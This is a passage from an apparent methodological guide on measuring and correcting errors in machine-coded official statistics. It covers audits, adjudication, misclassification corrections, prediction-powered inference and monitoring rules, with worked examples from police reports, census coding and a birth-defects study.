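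The usual remedy is adjudication, in which another expert reviews each disagreement and decides which code, if either, is right. The expert should not know which code came from the machine. An expert who is always right would find at least 285 of the machine's 300 errors by reviewing at most 785 cases. If the expert chose the wrong code in 10% of the 770 cases where one of the two was right, the estimated error rate would be about 3.2%, close to the true 3%.

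Adjudication works much less well when the machine and the auditor make the same mistakes. Suppose they choose the same wrong code in 120 cases, perhaps because the model was trained on codes assigned in the auditor's office. Because the two codes match, those cases never reach the expert, and the estimated error rate falls to 1.8%. A larger audit by the same staff would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

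To find shared mistakes, the agency also has to have other people recode some of the agreements. In this example, 300 randomly chosen agreements would contain about four hidden errors. The recoders should come from outside the office if possible, since outsiders are less likely to share its habits.

Repeated coding can show how often auditors are wrong. If two auditors each make unrelated errors in 5% of cases, they disagree in up to 9.75%, so an agency that observes this much disagreement can work back to the 5%. It can then correct its estimate of the machine's error rate without adjudication:

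**machine error = 1 − (1 − disagreement with the auditor) ÷ (1 − auditor error)**

With the figures above, the machine's estimated error rate is 1 − 0.9215 ÷ 0.95, or 3%. This estimate is sensitive to the auditor's error rate. If the agency assumed that the auditor's error rate was 4% instead of 5%, it would estimate the machine's at 4%. If it assumed 6%, the estimate would be 2%.

Shared mistakes affect this correction even more than they affect adjudication. In the example with 120 shared errors, the machine and the auditor disagree in only 5.6% of cases, and the formula gives a machine error rate of 0.6%. Adjudication, which is more expensive, is therefore safer unless the agency has good evidence that the machine's errors and the auditor's are unrelated.

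Having the same auditor code the cases twice is less useful because it measures only consistency, and an auditor who has misunderstood a rule may make the same mistake both times. Lyberg reports that in the evaluation of the 1965 Swedish census, the three skilled coders coded their material again after three weeks, a gap that made it harder to remember their first answers.

### From wrong codes to wrong totals

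Most users of official statistics see totals and percentages, and a classifier that makes fewer errors can produce less accurate ones. *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier* (Scholtus and van Delden, 2020) illustrates this with research on Dutch police reports, in which a program had to decide which of 980,000 reports from 2016 involved cybercrime. Two people had labelled a random sample of 1,718 reports, of which 168 were cyber-related.

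| Model | Cybercrimes missed | Other crimes included | Total errors | Reports counted as cybercrime | Error in the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35 | 33 | 68 | 166 | −0.1 points |
| Retrained | 29 | 51 | 80 | 190 | +1.3 points |
| Hypothetical | 32 | 14 | 46 | 150 | −1.0 points |

The basic model misses some cybercrimes and wrongly includes some other crimes, and these errors almost cancel out in the total. Researchers then retrained the model for particular types of crime. The retrained model missed fewer cybercrimes, but it included so many other crimes that its total for all 980,000 reports would be about 12,500 too high. Scholtus and van Delden invented the third model, which makes fewer errors of both kinds than the basic one but has a larger error in the total.

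A bigger file does not reduce this bias. With almost a million reports, the random part of the error is only about 0.02 percentage points, so the retrained model would produce a very precise figure that is 1.3 points too high. The basic model's bias is less certain than the table suggests, because with a sample of 1,718 its margin of error is about 0.9 points.

The bias can affect trends less than levels. If the share of cybercrime changes slowly, the bias is similar each year and mostly disappears when users compare two years. But the errors also make real changes look smaller. If the true share rose by five points, the retrained model would show a rise of about four. An agency that switched from the basic model to the retrained one between two years would report a rise of 1.4 points even if the true share had stayed the same.

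For totals of money, the size of a miscoded business also matters, because one large business can outweigh hundreds of small ones. An audit of a business register should therefore give large firms a higher chance of selection. *Quantifying the effect of classification errors on the accuracy of mixed-source statistics* simulates how such errors affect turnover figures in the car trade, and examines how much checking selected businesses by hand improves them.

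### Comparisons between people

Errors that cancel out in a total can still distort a comparison. Suppose a file contains 1,000 welders, of whom 20% have a lung disease, and 1,000 electricians, of whom 5% do. If 100 people in each group are miscoded as the other occupation, the file still shows 1,000 of each. But 18.5% of the people coded as welders have the disease, compared with 6.5% of those coded as electricians, so the disease looks 2.8 times as common among welders instead of four times.

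Li, Scholtus and van Delden address comparisons between groups, such as mean income by level of education, in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics*. TeBlunthuis (2023) warns in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even highly accurate classifiers can produce misleading results in later analysis. The paper's review of published work found that communication researchers largely ignore the problem. Errors that are more common in one group than another can also make the groups appear to differ when they do not.

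Lyberg reports that in the 1965 Swedish study of job changes, false changes inflated the estimates for some categories by 100–200%. An autocoder may measure job changes better than clerks because it codes more consistently, but only until the agency replaces the model.

### Correcting a total with a misclassification table

An audit gives the agency a misclassification table, which counts how often each true category received each code. The agency can use it to correct a total. For a single category, the table gives the machine's sensitivity, the share of true members that it identifies, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. Then

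**true share = (machine's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The retrained police model has a sensitivity of 82.7% and a specificity of 96.7%. If it classed 15% of the next year's reports as cybercrime, the corrected share would be 0.117 ÷ 0.794, or 14.7%.

Another method, the calibration estimator, starts from the model's answers. In the sample, 139 of the 190 reports that the model classed as cybercrime were actually cybercrime, as were 29 of the other 1,528. Applying these rates to the next year gives an estimated cybercrime share of 0.15 × 139/190 + 0.85 × 29/1,528, or 12.6%.

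The two results differ because each method assumes that something different has stayed the same. If cybercrime becomes more common, a report that the model classes as cybercrime is more likely to be one, so the old rate of 139 in 190 is too low. The model's sensitivity and specificity may be unchanged, in which case 14.7% is the better estimate. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) proves that the bias of the calibration estimator grows in proportion to the change in the true share, and that a larger sample from the old period does not reduce it. It advises against using the estimator on a time series without new test data for each period.

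But with a fresh random sample, the calibration estimator is the better choice. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods for a weak classifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%. Half of the population belonged to the category, and the test sample had 1,000 cases. The table gives the typical size of the error, including bias and chance.

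| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Test sample alone, ignoring the machine | 1.6 points |
| Machine's total, uncorrected | 5.0 points |
| Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | 5.0 points |
| Calibration estimator | 1.5 points |

Correcting with sensitivity and specificity removed almost all of the bias but added so much random error that the result was no better. The formula's denominator is only 0.3 for this classifier, which magnifies any error in the inputs. The calibration estimator did only slightly better than the human labels alone, so the classifier contributed almost nothing.

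Researchers who use language models to grade answers face the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Its raw results overstate a system's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understate it if the true figure is higher. They recommend correcting with sensitivity and specificity because this still works when the share of correct answers differs between the test set and the human-labelled set. To make the estimate more precise, they first label a small pilot set and use it to decide how many correct and wrong answers to label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

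Both corrections fail if the model starts making different kinds of mistakes. If victims of ordinary theft began to mention their phones more often, the police model might class more of those reports as cybercrime. Its specificity would fall, and only a new audit would show it.

The number of occupation codes adds another difficulty. A full table for the American Community Survey's 570 occupations would have 324,900 cells, most of them empty after any affordable audit. An agency can instead correct broad groups, or correct one occupation at a time by treating it as a yes-or-no question. It should apply either correction only to the accepted cases, then add the cases that clerks coded, which also contain errors.

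### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the machine's codes for the whole file and uses an audit sample to estimate how far they are off. As Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain, treating predictions as true introduces bias, but ignoring them wastes information. For a percentage, the formula is

**estimate = machine's share in the whole file + (true share in the sample − machine's share in the sample)**

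Suppose the retrained police model classed 11.3% of all reports from 2016 as cybercrime. In the sample, the true share was 1.3 percentage points lower than the model's, so the estimate is 10.0%, with a margin of error of about 1.0 point. The sample alone would give a margin of 1.4 points, and reducing that to 1.0 would take almost twice as many labelled reports.

If the classifier is poor, the basic version can be less accurate than using the sample alone. With the weak classifier that Kloos and colleagues tested, the typical error of the estimate would be 1.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the sample alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the classifier's contribution by a factor chosen to reduce the random error. If the predictions are useless, the factor is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

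Researchers can use the same idea for averages and for associations between variables. *AI Predictions Cannot Replace Surveys, but May Augment Them*, an August 2026 conference paper, applies it to two U.S. surveys on health and social attitudes, using the much larger American Community Survey to make their estimates more precise. Statistics Sweden's recoding of its business register has a similar design. According to *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1*, models code the entire register, and staff use those codes to get more information from a hand-coded sample.

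The correction is valid only if the audit sample comes from the same file, with weights if some cases had a higher chance of selection. The method also treats the auditors' codes as true, so if auditors put too many people into a catch-all category, the corrected total for that category will also be too high.

None of these methods corrects individual records. But TeBlunthuis shows that a researcher estimating an association between variables can use a sample of correctly labelled cases to correct the estimate directly, even if the classifier falls short of the usual accuracy standards.

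### Leaving out the cases the machine could not code

Researchers with little money for clerks may drop the cases that the software didn't code. In *Demographic Differences and Potential Bias From Automated Occupation Coding Among Mothers*, Oluwafemi, Agopian and colleagues tested the effect of doing this in a Texas study of babies born with a cleft lip or cleft palate. They used NIOCCS, a free coding program from the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

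The program coded 9,335 of 10,207 mothers, or 91.5%. Of the other 872, one of the researchers coded 287 by hand, and the rest had no usable information about their work. After leaving out mothers without paid jobs, the team had 1,574 mothers of babies with clefts and a comparison group of 2,291 mothers of babies without birth defects.

| Mothers in the comparison group | Coded by machine | Coded by hand |
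|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,122 | 169 |
| Black | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Hispanic | 33.4% | 42.0% |
| Married | 69.9% | 59.8% |

Coverage also varied by occupation. People had to code 21.4% of mothers in transport jobs, 11.8% of those in office jobs and only 4% of those who were healthcare practitioners. Leaving out the hand-coded mothers would therefore make the sample less representative in several ways.

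Dropping the hand-coded mothers changed most odds ratios in the main results by less than 10%. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between an occupation and clefts, and 2 means that the odds of a cleft are twice as high for mothers in that occupation as for other working mothers. The largest change was for cleft palate among mothers in architecture and engineering, where the odds ratio rose from 2.64 to 3.18, a 20.5% increase.

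For the association between business and financial jobs and cleft palate, the odds ratio was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.10) without the hand-coded mothers and 1.38 (0.97 to 1.95) with them. The change is small, but a researcher who dropped these mothers would have reported the association as statistically significant, which it is not in the full data.

Oluwafemi and colleagues conclude that automatic coding may be enough for some research, but they still recommend hand coding when resources allow. Their results may not carry over to surveys with more deferred cases. People coded the occupations of only 7.4% of the working mothers, so dropping those cases could have had little effect on the results. In the American Community Survey, clerks still handle the codes for 48% of people. The study also used only 23 broad occupation groups. Nobody independently checked the machine's codes,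 so the study does not show how errors among the accepted cases affected the odds ratios.

A researcher who could afford to code only 100 of the 287 mothers could choose them at random and count each one 2.87 times. The analysis would still include mothers whose jobs are hard to code, at about a third of the cost, but the results would be less precise.

### When to act on an audit

An audit measures the machine's performance at one time, so an agency has to repeat it, as the Census Bureau does each month. The agency should decide in advance what result will trigger an alarm. If the normal error rate is 5% and auditors check 400 accepted cases a month, they would expect about 20 errors. An alarm set at 33 or more errors would then go off by chance in fewer than 1% of months.

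If the error rate jumped to 8%, this rule would trigger an alarm in almost half of months, so the agency would probably notice within two or three months. But if the rate rose to only 6%, the rule would trigger an alarm in about 4% of months, and the agency would wait about two years on average for the first one. It should therefore also combine the results over longer periods. After a year it would have 4,800 audited cases and a margin of error of 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a one-point rise.

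Without any human coding, the agency can monitor coverage, the number of cases given each code, and the distribution of scores, which the Census Bureau compared between its census and survey data. A sudden change in any of these is a warning sign, but it might reflect a real change in the workforce, so the agency should do an extra audit before changing the system.

The right response depends on where the auditors find the errors.

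| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More errors just above the threshold, few at high scores | Answers have become harder to code | Raise the threshold |
| More errors at high scores in a few codes | New kinds of job, new wording or faulty training codes | Send those codes to clerks and retrain the model |
| More errors at all scores after a change of questionnaire, data source or classification | The model no longer fits the data | Return to full review until a new model passes its tests |

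Raising the threshold works only if the score still separates right answers from wrong ones and clerks would code the borderline cases more accurately than the model. A change in the clerks' accuracy or in the cost of a review is also a reason to reset the threshold, even if the model's error rate has stayed the same.

Retraining is the better response to confident errors. The agency can use the audited cases for this, but it needs to set some aside to test the new model. It also has to choose a new threshold, and it should run both models on the same month's answers before switching. In the police example, that comparison would have revealed the artificial rise of 1.4 points.

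Full review is the safest response to a major change, but the agency may no longer have enough clerks. The Census Bureau's clerks would have to code responses from about twice as many people as they do now. In the injury survey, the machine assigned 95% of the nature codes in 2022, so full review would have given clerks 20 times as many of those codes to assign. An agency with so few clerks could return to full review only for the codes or data sources in which the audit found the problem. If the problem affected all of them, the agency would have to delay the statistics its clerks could not review in time.
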